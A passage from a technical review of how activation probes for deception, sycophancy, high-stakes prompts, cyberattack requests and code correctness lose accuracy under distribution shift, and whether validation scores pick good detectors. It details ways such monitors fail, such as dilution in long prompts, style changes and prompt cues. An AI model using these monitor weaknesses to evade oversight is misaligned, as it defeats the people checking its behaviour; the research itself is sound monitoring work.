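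The sycophancy test comes closest to changing only the topic. Both domains use the same exchange between a professor and an assistant, but the source domain covers cities, translations, companies and other claims, and the target domain covers arithmetic. The best probe's score fell from 0.976 to 0.879, and the others lost between 0.11 and 0.15. Bajwa and Poesio write that probes on AI Liar and maths "barely drop", which is fair for most of the AI Liar results but understates the drop on maths.

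The losses look much worse at the strict thresholds that rare-event monitors need. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best sycophancy probe caught 86.2% of sycophantic replies in the source domain and 20.0% in the maths data. The attention probe for high-stakes situations fell from 94.4% to 7.3%. Random guessing would catch 1%, so a monitor with an AUROC of 0.755 can be of little practical use at this threshold.

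These figures all measure drops. Bajwa and Poesio fitted no probes on the target data, so their results alone can't show how much of the loss occurred because the targets were hard. Scores from a larger model suggest that at least two of the targets are quite readable.

### Higher scores from larger models

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) used much the same instructed pairs with Llama-3.3-70B. Bajwa and Poesio report that its logistic-regression probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 on Roleplaying, while their own best probe reached 0.706. So a direction fitted on short facts under honest and deceptive prompts can detect roleplayed lies very well, at least in one large model.

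*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports similarly strong transfer across six outside datasets. The researchers trained probes on synthetic messages from GPT-4o and tested them on conversations, medical records, mental-health posts and tool-use exchanges with an assistant. They discarded ambiguous training examples and those that a word-count classifier could label too easily from words such as "minor" or "trivial". With activations from Llama-3.3-70B, the mean AUROC was above 0.91. Bajwa and Poesio put the score of this paper's attention probe on Anthropic-HH at about 0.96, compared with 0.755 for their own.

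GPT-4o labelled both the source and the target data, so the probe could have succeeded by learning GPT-4o's particular idea of high stakes, although human annotators largely agreed with the labels. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier. Single words could also cause errors. The probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

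The researchers also found that as few as 32 labelled examples from a target domain improved the probe, so a mean above 0.91 still left room for improvement. With more examples, the probe overtook a prompted Llama-3.3-70B that had outperformed it. Some targets were also hard, since scores were lower on datasets where human annotators disagreed more about what counts as high-stakes.

### Does model size explain the difference?

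Bajwa and Poesio think model size is the most plausible reason for their lower scores. They cite Marks and Tegmark's finding that truth has a clearer linear representation in larger models. They also cite the high-stakes study, in which the same probe scored 0.887 on a model with 8 billion parameters, 0.913 on one with 27 billion and 0.916 on one with 70 billion.

That comparison supports only a small effect. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raises the score by 0.029, while the difference on Anthropic-HH is about 0.205. If the three scores are averages over the six outside datasets, size could explain the Anthropic-HH difference only if all of the improvement came from that dataset. The other five would have had to average 0.913 with the small model and 0.907 with the large one. That is possible, but a better representation of high stakes would probably help on more than one dataset.

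The two studies differ in other ways that could affect their results. Bajwa and Poesio used a subsample of the training data, ran the model at reduced numerical precision, removed the formatting tokens and chose the layer with a different kind of probe. The comparison on Roleplaying has the same weakness, because nobody seems to have run the identical procedure on both models.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tests the effect of model size more cleanly, using four models from one family, Gemma 3, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Kumar built three datasets of 2,000 examples each. In the first, a system prompt tells the model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. The second contains roleplayed deception. The third contains answers from the MASK benchmark that contradict the model's estimated belief.

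For each model and dataset, he trained a logistic-regression probe on the last token of the reply, then tested it on all three datasets. This design supplies the target-trained comparison at no extra cost, because the probe trained on each dataset is the comparison for the other two. Those comparisons scored between 0.982 and 1.000. The scores on new datasets were far lower:

| Trained on, then tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
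|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies, roleplay | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Instructed lies, MASK | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Roleplay, instructed lies | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Roleplay, MASK | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| MASK, instructed lies | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| MASK, roleplay | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |
| Average | 0.532 | 0.545 | 0.575 | 0.418 |

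The average score across all 24 tests is 0.517, close to guessing, and the largest model did worst. A second table in the paper gives averages of 0.711 for the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.602 for the largest. These averages don't match the individual scores, but they also decline with model size. The probes trained on instructed lies and tested on roleplay most closely match Bajwa and Poesio's experiment, and they also did no better on larger models.

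Eleven of the 24 scores are below 0.5. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.147 on MASK. Reversing its sign would raise this to 0.853, but knowing to do so would require labelled examples from MASK, and the reversed probe would fail on the data it was trained on.

The gap for that probe is 0.853 (1.000 minus 0.147), so nearly all the loss seems to come from poor transfer. However, the target-trained score may overstate how easy deception is to detect. Kumar notes that system prompts create the contrast in all three datasets, and the MASK probe reached 1.00 even in the smallest model, so the target-trained probe could have relied on a cue in the prompts.

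His results on instructed lies point to such a cue. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. The probe still detected these about as well as the real lies, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 in the 4-billion-parameter model. It had evidently learned to detect the instruction to lie, whether or not the model lied. A roleplayed lie may not come with the same kind of instruction, so there is no reason to expect such a probe to detect it.

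Pooling may explain part of the difference from the better results. On Roleplaying, Bajwa and Poesio's logistic-regression probe scored 0.554 with the last token, about the same as Kumar's probes on his own roleplay data. Mean pooling raised the score by 0.15 to 0.706, still 0.26 below the 70-billion-parameter result. Model size could explain much of the remaining gap. But the evidence doesn't support relying on size as a remedy, especially since Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe on the same 70-billion-parameter model fell to 0.438 when von Klinski and colleagues tested it with a persona's prompt.

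### Harmful prompts from other datasets

A detector can do much worse on a new dataset even when the concept seems the same. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained detectors for harmful prompts on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. Each detector was a support vector machine that read the last token at the last layer.

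Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets was between 98.8% and 100%. On harmful prompts from HarmBench it was between 0% and 30.5%, and on AdvBench between 0.4% and 43.4%. Larger models didn't help consistently. The two Llama models illustrate this, with the share of prompts that each detector flagged as harmful:

| Model | Source of harmful training prompts | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) | Dolly (harmless) |
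|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTails | 13.0% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.5% | 0.4% | 5.4% |

These numbers aren't comparable to those in the deception studies, though they look worse than any of them. Each new dataset contains only one class, and Wang and colleagues report accuracy at the original threshold, so a general fall in scores could explain many of the misses.

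A badly placed threshold can't fully explain the lost detection, though. On the larger Llama model, the detector trained on BeaverTails flagged 14.4% of the harmless Dolly prompts and missed 87.0% of the harmful HarmBench prompts. Every flagged harmless prompt scored above every missed harmful one, so at least $0.144 \times 0.870$, or 12.5%, of the comparisons between the two sets were in the wrong order. The AUROC was therefore at most about 0.87, and it could have been far lower, since one threshold gives only one point on the curve. In nine of the fourteen combinations of model and training data, the detector flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench.

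Wang and colleagues tested what the detectors had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with something innocent while keeping their structure, such as changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". Detectors trained on the original datasets still flagged between 63% and 92% of the edited prompts. After GPT-4o paraphrased the edited prompts into other sentence patterns, the detectors flagged between 0% and 17% of them.

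That recovery isn't very reassuring, because a detector that treats any unfamiliar wording as harmless would also pass the paraphrases, and it would miss most of HarmBench. The edited prompts are stronger evidence. They show that the structure of a request was often enough to trigger the detector without any harmful content. A simple word-count classifier also scored between 84% and 100% on the source data. The loss in this experiment probably began with the failure of the first premise, since harmful and harmless prompts differed in style as well as in harm, and HarmBench doesn't share BeaverTails' style.

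### From short to long contexts

A detector can also fail when the harmful request stays the same and only the surrounding text grows. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which covers Google's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones. To make the long prompts, they put a request at the beginning or end of a large body of code, or just before its last part. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

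Mean pooling dilutes a short passage more as the prompt gets longer. A 200-token harmful request makes up half of a 400-token prompt but only about 0.02% of a 900,000-token one.

Learned attention only delays the problem. If the harmful tokens have an attention score of 5 and all others have 0, each harmful token gets about 148 times as much weight as another token. That would give them over 99% of the weight in the 400-token prompt but only about 3% in the long one. The results follow this pattern:

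| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean pooling | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Learned attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Learned attention, with long prompts in training | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Learned attention in a sliding window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The third probe, trained on the target domain, is the comparison. It missed almost none of the long attacks, so they can be detected. The ordinary attention probe's miss rate was about 87 percentage points higher. These error rates use a threshold that Kramár and colleagues fixed on short prompts, with a heavy penalty for false alarms on ordinary traffic. The ordinary attention probe raised virtually no false alarms on long prompts, so a lower threshold would probably have caught some of the attacks it missed.

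The last probe in the table avoided most of the loss without training on long examples. It averages scores over 10 tokens at a time and uses the highest average, so text outside that window can't dilute a short harmful passage. Adding long prompts to the training data worked slightly better but took 22 times as much compute. Using the highest score means that every extra stretch of harmless text is another chance for a false alarm. One variant that used the highest single-token score missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

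Kramár and colleagues also tested conversations that begin innocently and turn malicious over several turns. The attention probe missed 35.91% of these, although its training data included similar conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to classify the same conversations, missed 20.85% of them, compared with 16.01% of the short attacks. The longer conversations seem somewhat harder to detect even for a system that doesn't depend on a single layer's activations.

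### Which shifts cost most

Detection seems to drop relatively little on new topics if the template and the meaning of the label stay the same. In the sycophancy results, such a change lowered AUROC by roughly 0.10 to 0.15 in a small model. A detector can still be useful as a first filter after a drop of that size, but the drop can make a strict alarm threshold unreliable.

Almost all detection can be lost when the concept is realised differently, as Kumar's averages near 0.5 show for three kinds of deception. The effects of format and style are harder to measure because they usually change along with something else. Kumar did vary style alone, asking for replies in pirate speech, slang and six other styles, and the mean AUROC of the largest model's probe fell to 0.485 (more varied training data largely repaired this). The effect of length depends on the pooling method, since the same change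 from short to long prompts ruined detection with one method and hardly affected it with another.

The loss also depends on which domain the probe is trained on. In Kumar's 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on roleplay had an AUROC of 0.874 on instructed lies, but one trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.512 on roleplay. The two domains differ by the same amount in both directions, so no measure of that difference could have predicted both results. Roleplay scenarios may be more varied, so that a probe trained on them has to find something that instructed lies share, while a probe trained on instructed lies can rely on their prompts.

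The third premise therefore holds for some combinations of source, target and detector but is badly wrong for others. Validation scores don't distinguish these cases, because the same probes, with near-perfect scores on held-out facts, transferred well to AI Liar and failed on Roleplaying.

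## Whether the best validation score picks the best detector

The fourth premise is that the candidate with the best validation score in the source domain also detects best in new domains. The candidates may be different methods, such as LAT and logistic regression, or directions from different training sets. Researchers have compared both kinds of candidate and found that the validation score is a fair guide under some mild shifts but close to useless under stronger ones.

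### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that source scores predict target scores can mean several things. It can mean that the scores themselves carry over, so a direction with an AUROC of 0.95 in the source domain should get about 0.95 in the target domain. It can mean that only the ranking carries over, so a candidate that beats another in the source domain should also beat it in the target domain. Or it can mean only that a candidate with a low source score will also score low in the target domain, however the other candidates do.

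Suppose three candidates score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60 in the source domain. If they score 0.80, 0.75 and 0.55 in the target domain, the source scores are too high for all three but rank them correctly. If they instead score 0.70, 0.85 and 0.55, a developer who chooses the candidate with the best source score chooses the wrong one, but is still right to reject the weakest.

The losses on new domains already show that the level often fails. The fourth premise is about order, which Spearman's rank correlation measures. Rank the $n$ candidates in each domain, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of candidate $i$. Without ties, the coefficient is

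$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

It is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. However, it counts a swap between 0.80 and 0.79 as heavily as one between 0.80 and 0.50. A developer cares more about how much detection the choice gives up:

$$\text{cost} = \max_v A_T(v) - A_T(\hat v), \qquad \hat v = \arg\max_v A_S(v).$$

In the second case above, the cost is $0.85 - 0.70 = 0.15$.

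### Six predictors of code correctness

The comparison in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) allows both calculations. A language model, either Qwen3-Coder-30B or gpt-oss-20b, writes up to ten programs for each problem, then answers "Yes" or "No" to whether each one is correct. The predictors estimate either whether the program passes its tests or whether the model's verdict on it is right.

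To test a shift of language, they fitted each predictor on programs in Python, C++ or Java and applied it to programs in another of the three. The problems came from one shared set, but no problem was in both the training and the test data. The benchmark shift was between LiveCodeBench, which has algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use software libraries.

The simplest predictor is confidence, the probability that the model gives to its own one-word answer. Logistic regression and LAT read the activation at the last token of the question. The value probe and counterfactual simulation use a causal method explained below. The sixth predictor, EigenScore, measures how much several solutions to one problem differ, so it can't rank single programs. Campos and colleagues chose each predictor's layer using only source data.

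These are the AUROCs for whether Qwen3-Coder's programs are correct, averaged over languages:

| Predictor | Same language | Rank | New language | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.878 | 1 | 0.790 | 4 |
| Value probe | 0.861 | 2 | 0.810 | 1 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.848 | 3 | 0.806 | 2 |
| LAT | 0.807 | 4 | 0.799 | 3 |
| Confidence | 0.759 | 5 | 0.755 | 5 |

The rank differences are −3, 1, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 12. Spearman's coefficient is therefore $1 - 72/120 = 0.4$. Without confidence, the sum is still 12 but there are only four candidates, so the coefficient falls to $1 - 72/60 = -0.2$.

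Five points provide little evidence. Of the 120 possible orders of five candidates, 31 have a coefficient of at least 0.4, so chance alone would produce such a result 26% of the time. The coefficient would have to be at least 0.9 for that probability to fall below 5%. Here, leaving out one predictor changed the coefficient's sign.

Logistic regression, chosen by its validation score, scores 0.020 lower than the value probe. Campos and colleagues found that rerunning the same configuration on another machine could change a result by that much, so the choice did no clear harm. On gpt-oss the coefficient is about 0.2 and the shortfall is 0.017. In both models, the predictors' scores are closer together in a new language than in the old one, so a bad choice makes less difference.

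For the other task, judging whether the model's verdict is right, Campos and colleagues report results for every pair of languages. Two models and six pairs give 12 cases, each with a choice among four predictors (LAT is only for program correctness). The predictor with the best score in the source language was also the best in the new language in 8 of the 12 cases, while a random pick would be the best in 3 on average. Its score in the new language was on average 0.017 below that of the best predictor, compared with 0.055 for a random pick. These scores are averages over three ways of dividing the problems, so a developer with a single division would probably choose worse, and the 12 cases share data. Still, the results give decent support to the premise when only the programming language changes.

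Some failures were larger. When the training programs were in C++, logistic regression had the best source score for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts (0.874), ahead of counterfactual simulation (0.854) and the value probe (0.814). This order was reversed on both Python and Java. On Python, logistic regression scored 0.636 and the value probe scored 0.731.

Nor did rejection always work. After training on Python, confidence had the lowest source score, but it beat logistic regression on both C++ and Java. (The gaps, 0.009 and 0.051, are no larger than the variation between divisions of the problems.)

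The best detector also depends on the task. Much of the AUROC in these tests comes from recognising problems that the model tends to get wrong. For choosing among several programs for one problem, only comparisons within that problem matter. Every predictor of program correctness scored between 0.58 and 0.64 on those comparisons in a new language. Confidence did best for Qwen3-Coder, though it was last in both columns of the table, so selecting by a validation score pooled across problems would have ruled it out.

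### When the new benchmark is harder

Changing the benchmark had larger and less expected effects. For Qwen3-Coder's programs, logistic regression and LAT tied at 0.844 on LiveCodeBench. On BigCodeBench, logistic regression scored 0.656, the highest of the five, and LAT scored 0.580, the lowest. As with saturated scores, the tie gave no basis for choosing between the two methods, even though 0.844 is well below the maximum.

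Most of LAT's drop of 0.264 comes from BigCodeBench being hard rather than from poor transfer. LAT fitted on BigCodeBench itself reached only 0.590, a gap of 0.010 from the transferred version. Confidence also fell, from 0.815 to 0.650, although it has no direction that could point the wrong way and its only setting is a temperature that rescales the model's probabilities. The model also judged its own programs less accurately on BigCodeBench, with a balanced accuracy of 58.3% against 74.4% on LiveCodeBench.

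A better method could, however, detect somewhat more. Logistic regression fitted on BigCodeBench scored 0.688, which is 0.108 more than LAT fitted on LiveCodeBench. The size of this gap depends on which detector trained on BigCodeBench is used for comparison.

In the other direction, from BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench, the target is the easier benchmark, and a low source score is a poor guide to how a candidate will do on it. LAT scored only 0.590 on BigCodeBench, so a developer with a cutoff of 0.6 would have rejected it, but it scored 0.731 on LiveCodeBench. Logistic regression had the best score on BigCodeBench, 0.688, so a developer choosing by validation score would have picked it. On LiveCodeBench it scored 0.697, the lowest of the five candidates and 0.118 below the value probe and confidence, which tied for the best score at 0.815.

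### Causal subspaces

A direction can correlate with a concept without affecting the model's behavior. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) proposes looking only for features that do affect behavior. It assumes that a model that reliably gets a task right must have a systematic way of solving it, and will use the same method on new examples. Features that are part of that method should then predict better on new data than features that merely correlate with it.

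Campos and colleagues adapted this idea to code. They look for a subspace, a small set of directions, that controls the model's verdict. Let $h_b$ be the activation for one program, the base, and $h_s$ the activation for another, the source. (This "source" is a single program, not the source domain.) The columns of the matrix $R$ are six perpendicular directions of length 1. The intervention is

$$h_{b\leftarrow s} = h_b + RR^{\top}(h_s - h_b).$$

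This replaces the base's components along the six directions with those of the source and leaves the rest of the base unchanged. With a single direction, $(1, 0, 0)$, a base of $(-2, 1, 0)$ and a source of $(3, 0, 5)$ would give $(3, 1, 0)$. The model then continues its calculation from the altered activation. Training uses only programs for which the model's verdict was correct, and adjusts $R$ until the model gives the verdict it gave for the source program.

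Counterfactual simulation inserts a new program's six coordinates into 16 fixed bases and averages the probability that the model gives the same verdict as it gave for the new program. If the activation clearly encodes "No", inserting it should push most of the bases to "No" as well. If the model's verdict was uncertain, the push will be weak and the verdict is more likely to be wrong. The value probe applies logistic regression to the six coordinates without intervening on the model. For verdicts, its score is the distance between its predicted probability and one half.

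For Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, logistic regression on the full activation, counterfactual simulation and the value probe had nearly identical in-distribution AUROCs of 0.761, 0.759 and 0.758. In a new language, logistic regression fell to 0.668, while the two causal methods, counterfactual simulation and the value probe, fell to 0.728. The value probe beat the best non-causal predictor by an average of 0.042 ± 0.021. Three random six-dimensional subspaces did no better than the full activation, so the small number of dimensions can't explain the gain.

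That advantage was limited. On gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead in a new language. Neither beat the best non-causal method at predicting program correctness on either model. When trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench, all the trained predictors of Qwen3-Coder's verdicts scored below 0.5.

On gpt-oss, the causal test did not work as a second way to choose among candidate subspaces using source data. The test measures how often swapping a subspace produces the intended verdict. Subspaces where the swap worked more than 90% of the time had AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.58 under shift, no better than random subspaces, while some where it worked 54% to 64% of the time did better. A subspace can control the verdict without showing whether the verdict is right, so this case gives little support to Zou and colleagues' argument that control makes a reading method more trustworthy.

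### Truth probes on 18 datasets

An earlier comparison, *How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024), covers many more candidates. It uses eight ways of finding a direction on each of 18 datasets, at ten layers of Llama-2-13b-chat. Each of the roughly 1,500 resulting probes is tested on all 18 datasets, which range from film reviews and science questions to simple statements about cities.

Recovered accuracy is a probe's accuracy on a new dataset divided by that of the best probe trained on that dataset. From layer 13 upwards, 36% of the probes had a recovered accuracy above 80%. The best, a difference-of-means probe, averaged 92.8%.

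These percentages look better than they are because guessing also recovers a good deal. If the target-trained probe is 95% accurate on a yes–no task, guessing recovers 53% of that accuracy, and an accuracy of 76% is enough to recover 80%. Recovering 92.8% would still mean an accuracy of about 88%, far above chance.

The comparison shows that some of the candidates were good general truth detectors, but not that a validation score would have found them. The best probe was chosen by comparing probes in pairs on datasets that neither had been trained on, so repeating the selection would require labels from those datasets.

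Accuracy within a dataset is a particularly poor way to compare training sets. Probes trained and tested on the same set of simple statements from *The Geometry of Truth* can exceed 97% accuracy. For the science questions in arc_easy, one of the easiest sets in the comparison, the author used an accuracy of 80% as a check on the code. Yet arc_easy and the other question sets from Zou and colleagues' paper were better training sets for other domains than the simple statements were, with one exception. A high score partly reflects how easy the questions are. Similarly, Kumar's probes trained on roleplay and on MASK both scored nearly perfectly on their own data, but in three of the four models the roleplay probe was far better at detecting instructed lies.

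*From Signals to Transfer* (2026), a study of probes for uncertainty, found even less consistent results for some features that reduce the differences between layers to a single number. Probes from two training sets sometimes ranked the same target examples in nearly opposite orders. A probe given only one number has little to learn except the sign, and the sign differed between datasets.

### Why the covariance correction changes places

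In the truth-probe comparison, linear discriminant analysis, which corrects the mean difference for the covariance of the activations, beat the plain difference of means in distribution but did worse out of distribution. A developer choosing between the two by validation score would therefore pick the worse detector for out-of-distribution data. In a comment on the post, a researcher who worked on *The Geometry of Truth* reported finding the same reversal.

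An example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the activations in each class follow a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, and that $\delta$ is the difference between the class means. The AUROC of a direction $w$ is then

$$A(w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\delta}{\sqrt{2\,w^{\top}\Sigma w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Take two dimensions with $\delta = (2, 0)$ and a variance of 1 in each. In the source domain, the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.9. In the target domain, they are uncorrelated.

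The difference of means gives the direction $(1, 0)$, which has an AUROC of 0.921 in both domains. The covariance correction gives $(1, -0.9)$, which uses the second coordinate to cancel noise in the first and raises the source AUROC to 0.999. In the target domain, the coordinates share no noise to cancel, so the second coordinate only adds noise and the AUROC falls to 0.853.

The same formula shows what does determine the target score. Let $w^*$ be the best direction in the target domain, and measure the angle between two directions with the target covariance:

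$$\cos_\Sigma(w, w^*) = \frac{w^{\top}\Sigma w^*}{\sqrt{(w^{\top}\Sigma w)(w^{*\top}\Sigma w^*)}}, \qquad \Phi^{-1}\big(A_T(w)\big) = \cos_\Sigma(w, w^*)\;\Phi^{-1}\big(A_T(w^*)\big).$$

This equation does not include the source score. In the example, the corrected direction has a cosine of 0.743 with the best target direction, and $0.743 \times 1.414 = 1.051$, which corresponds to 0.853.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports simulations with consistent results. Across several kinds of artificial data, the covariance-weighted cosine explained 96% or more of the variation in target AUROC, while the ordinary cosine explained between 1% and 55%. Two directions can therefore detect equally well even if their ordinary cosine is low, and a high ordinary cosine doesn't guarantee similar performance. Using the weighted cosine to choose a detector would require a direction fitted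 on labelled target data, and a developer who had those labels could deploy that direction instead.

### LAT against ordinary probes

Zou has objected to treating LAT as just another linear probe, arguing that ordinary probes often generalise poorly. If LAT has a lower validation score but generalises better, choosing by validation score would reject the better detector.

Campos and colleagues' results on program correctness give this claim some support. In a new language, LAT lost only 0.009 on Qwen3-Coder, while logistic regression lost 0.088. On gpt-oss the losses were 0.094 and 0.166. But LAT began lower, and a smaller loss doesn't make it the better detector. These are the two methods' scores on the new data:

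| Shift | Model | LAT | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| New language | Qwen3-Coder | 0.799 | 0.790 |
| New language | gpt-oss | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | Qwen3-Coder | 0.580 | 0.656 |
| LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | gpt-oss | 0.618 | 0.575 |
| BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-Coder | 0.731 | 0.697 |
| BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench | gpt-oss | 0.676 | 0.690 |

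Each method wins three times. LAT had some help from labels here, too, since Campos and colleagues needed them to pair a passing program with a failing one for the same problem.

*How well do truth probes generalise?* uses LAT with random pairs, which is closer to the version without labels. The methods it compares differed little on average, apart from the covariance correction, but the supervised methods seemed to do better than the unsupervised. So ordinary probes often generalise poorly, as Zou claimed, but there is no good evidence that LAT regularly avoids this problem.

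### Rankings under stronger shifts

Testing whether the size of the shift matters requires comparing the same candidates under several shifts. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) does this for methods that predict whether a model's answer is correct. It keeps the test data fixed and changes the training data, first to other datasets that include the same task and then to a different task, such as summarisation instead of question answering.

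Their measure, the prediction-rejection ratio, is 1 if the method rejects the worst answers first, as well as an oracle would, and 0 at chance. Ranking their 11 trained methods by results on short answers gives the following Spearman coefficients between performance in distribution and performance after each shift:

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Many other datasets, same task and different task | 0.13 | 0.57 |
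| One other dataset, same task | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| One dataset, different task | −0.13 | −0.10 |

All four coefficients are positive when the training data include the same task, and the other four, where the data don't include it, are close to zero or negative. With 11 methods, chance would produce a coefficient above about 0.54 only 5% of the time, so just two of the eight are convincing individually. Many of the methods are also variants of one another. But the pattern is what one would expect if validation scores rank candidates usefully under mild shifts and stop doing so as the shift grows.

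This differs slightly from the developer's situation, because the test data stay fixed and the in-distribution score comes from a probe trained on the target's own data, not from the probe under test. The comparison shows whether a method that works well in its own domain also transfers well. Because both probes are tested on the same data, a harder target can't explain the losses.

Three of the methods tested on Llama tied for the best in-distribution result, at 0.63. One is a small network that reads a middle layer, and the other two use attention patterns. After training on several datasets from a different task, they scored 0.35, 0.16 and −0.27, the last of which is below chance. Stacey and colleagues conclude that in-distribution results largely fail to show which design choices make a method robust.

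The probability that the model gave to its answer ranked seventh among the methods in distribution, with a score of 0.57. It needs no training, so its score was the same in every column, and it beat all the trained methods after every shift except one. In the code study, confidence also lost almost nothing in a new language. A trained probe and an untrained baseline look comparable on a validation score, but only the probe can learn something specific to the source domain.

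Training on many datasets reduces that risk, but it doesn't settle which probe to use. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports an experiment with 29 datasets in which each probe was trained on 28 and tested on the remaining one. The best design had an average AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.998 in distribution. More flexible designs did better on average, but the ranking varied by dataset. On InjecAgent, for instance, the linear probe caught the largest share of positive examples, and MultiMax, another design, caught the smallest.

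Even the way AUROC was calculated across datasets affected how the detectors ranked. When all the held-out scores were combined, a small neural network had an AUROC of 0.747 and a linear probe with mean pooling had 0.845. When AUROC was calculated separately for each dataset, the network averaged 0.844. The network ordered examples much better within a dataset than across datasets, so it is a better candidate for a monitor that will see one kind of data than for one that will see many.

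### Sparse autoencoders

If ordinary directions mix a concept with its confounds, it might help to separate the activation into cleaner parts first. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features, called latents, from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Many latents seem to respond to a single recognisable thing, so a probe that uses a few of them might rely on the concept itself rather than its confounds.

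Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 datasets with Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation AUROC and measured it on test data. If validation always picked the best method, adding sparse-autoencoder probes to the ordinary methods should not lower test performance. A sparse-autoencoder probe had the best validation score on 14 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly when these probes were included. The validation and test data came from the same distribution, so choosing among more candidates can lower test performance even without a distribution shift.

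For shifted data, they stopped choosing by validation score because the validation data are "unfaithful" to the test data. Instead, they compared one sparse-autoencoder probe with logistic regression on eight tasks where they had changed the language, altered names or used harder examples. Logistic regression generalised better overall. It had also done better in distribution, so the two methods ranked the same way on both kinds of data.

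In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 after the text was translated into French. One language model had described the latent as responding to mentions of living rooms, and another had rated it the most relevant of eight latents. Both were right about English, but when Kantamneni and colleagues tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent responded less to each of them than to English, and not at all to French.

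Removing latents that looked irrelevant raised AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 on this task and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it. So removing obvious confounds by reading the latents' descriptions could not have fixed the main problem, which was that the latent detected the English phrase rather than the idea. No English validation set could have distinguished the two.

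### Accuracy on the line

The best general evidence for the fourth premise comes from image classifiers. Miller, Taori and colleagues (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and measured each model's accuracy on familiar and on shifted images. They plotted the two accuracies against each other after applying $\Phi^{-1}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On many pairs of datasets, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line.

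For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the line explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version. For satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4%. The lines lie below the diagonal, which means that models were less accurate on the new data, sometimes by a lot, but their ranking stayed nearly the same. Changing the amount of training data or stopping training early moved a model along the line, not away from it.

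This may not hold for concept directions. The models on those lines range from poor to excellent, but candidate deception detectors may all score above 99%. On Miller and colleagues' stretched scale, 60% and 99.5% are 2.3 units apart, while 99.0% and 99.5% are only 0.25 apart. Scatter too small to notice across the whole line could therefore put the top candidates in any order.

There are also shifts with no linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. On Camelyon17, where the task is to find tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital, models that were 95% accurate on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% accurate on the new one.

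In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at the same slides and found that classifiers with better accuracy on familiar hospitals often had worse accuracy on the new one. Their experiment resembles probing more than Miller and colleagues' does, because they kept each network fixed and retrained only a linear classifier on its features. They varied the random seed and the length of training, and also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features. The inverse relationship was much clearer among the classifiers trained with this penalty. They also found inverse relationships, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets.

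Their explanation is that some features predict the label in the source domain but mislead elsewhere, which is the role of a confound in a contrastive pair. Suppose that a concept and a confound, each with independent noise of variance 1, both separate the source classes by 2, and that the confound carries no information in the target domain. For a direction that gives the concept a weight of 1, the formula from the covariance example gives these results:

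| Weight on the confound | Source AUROC | Target AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
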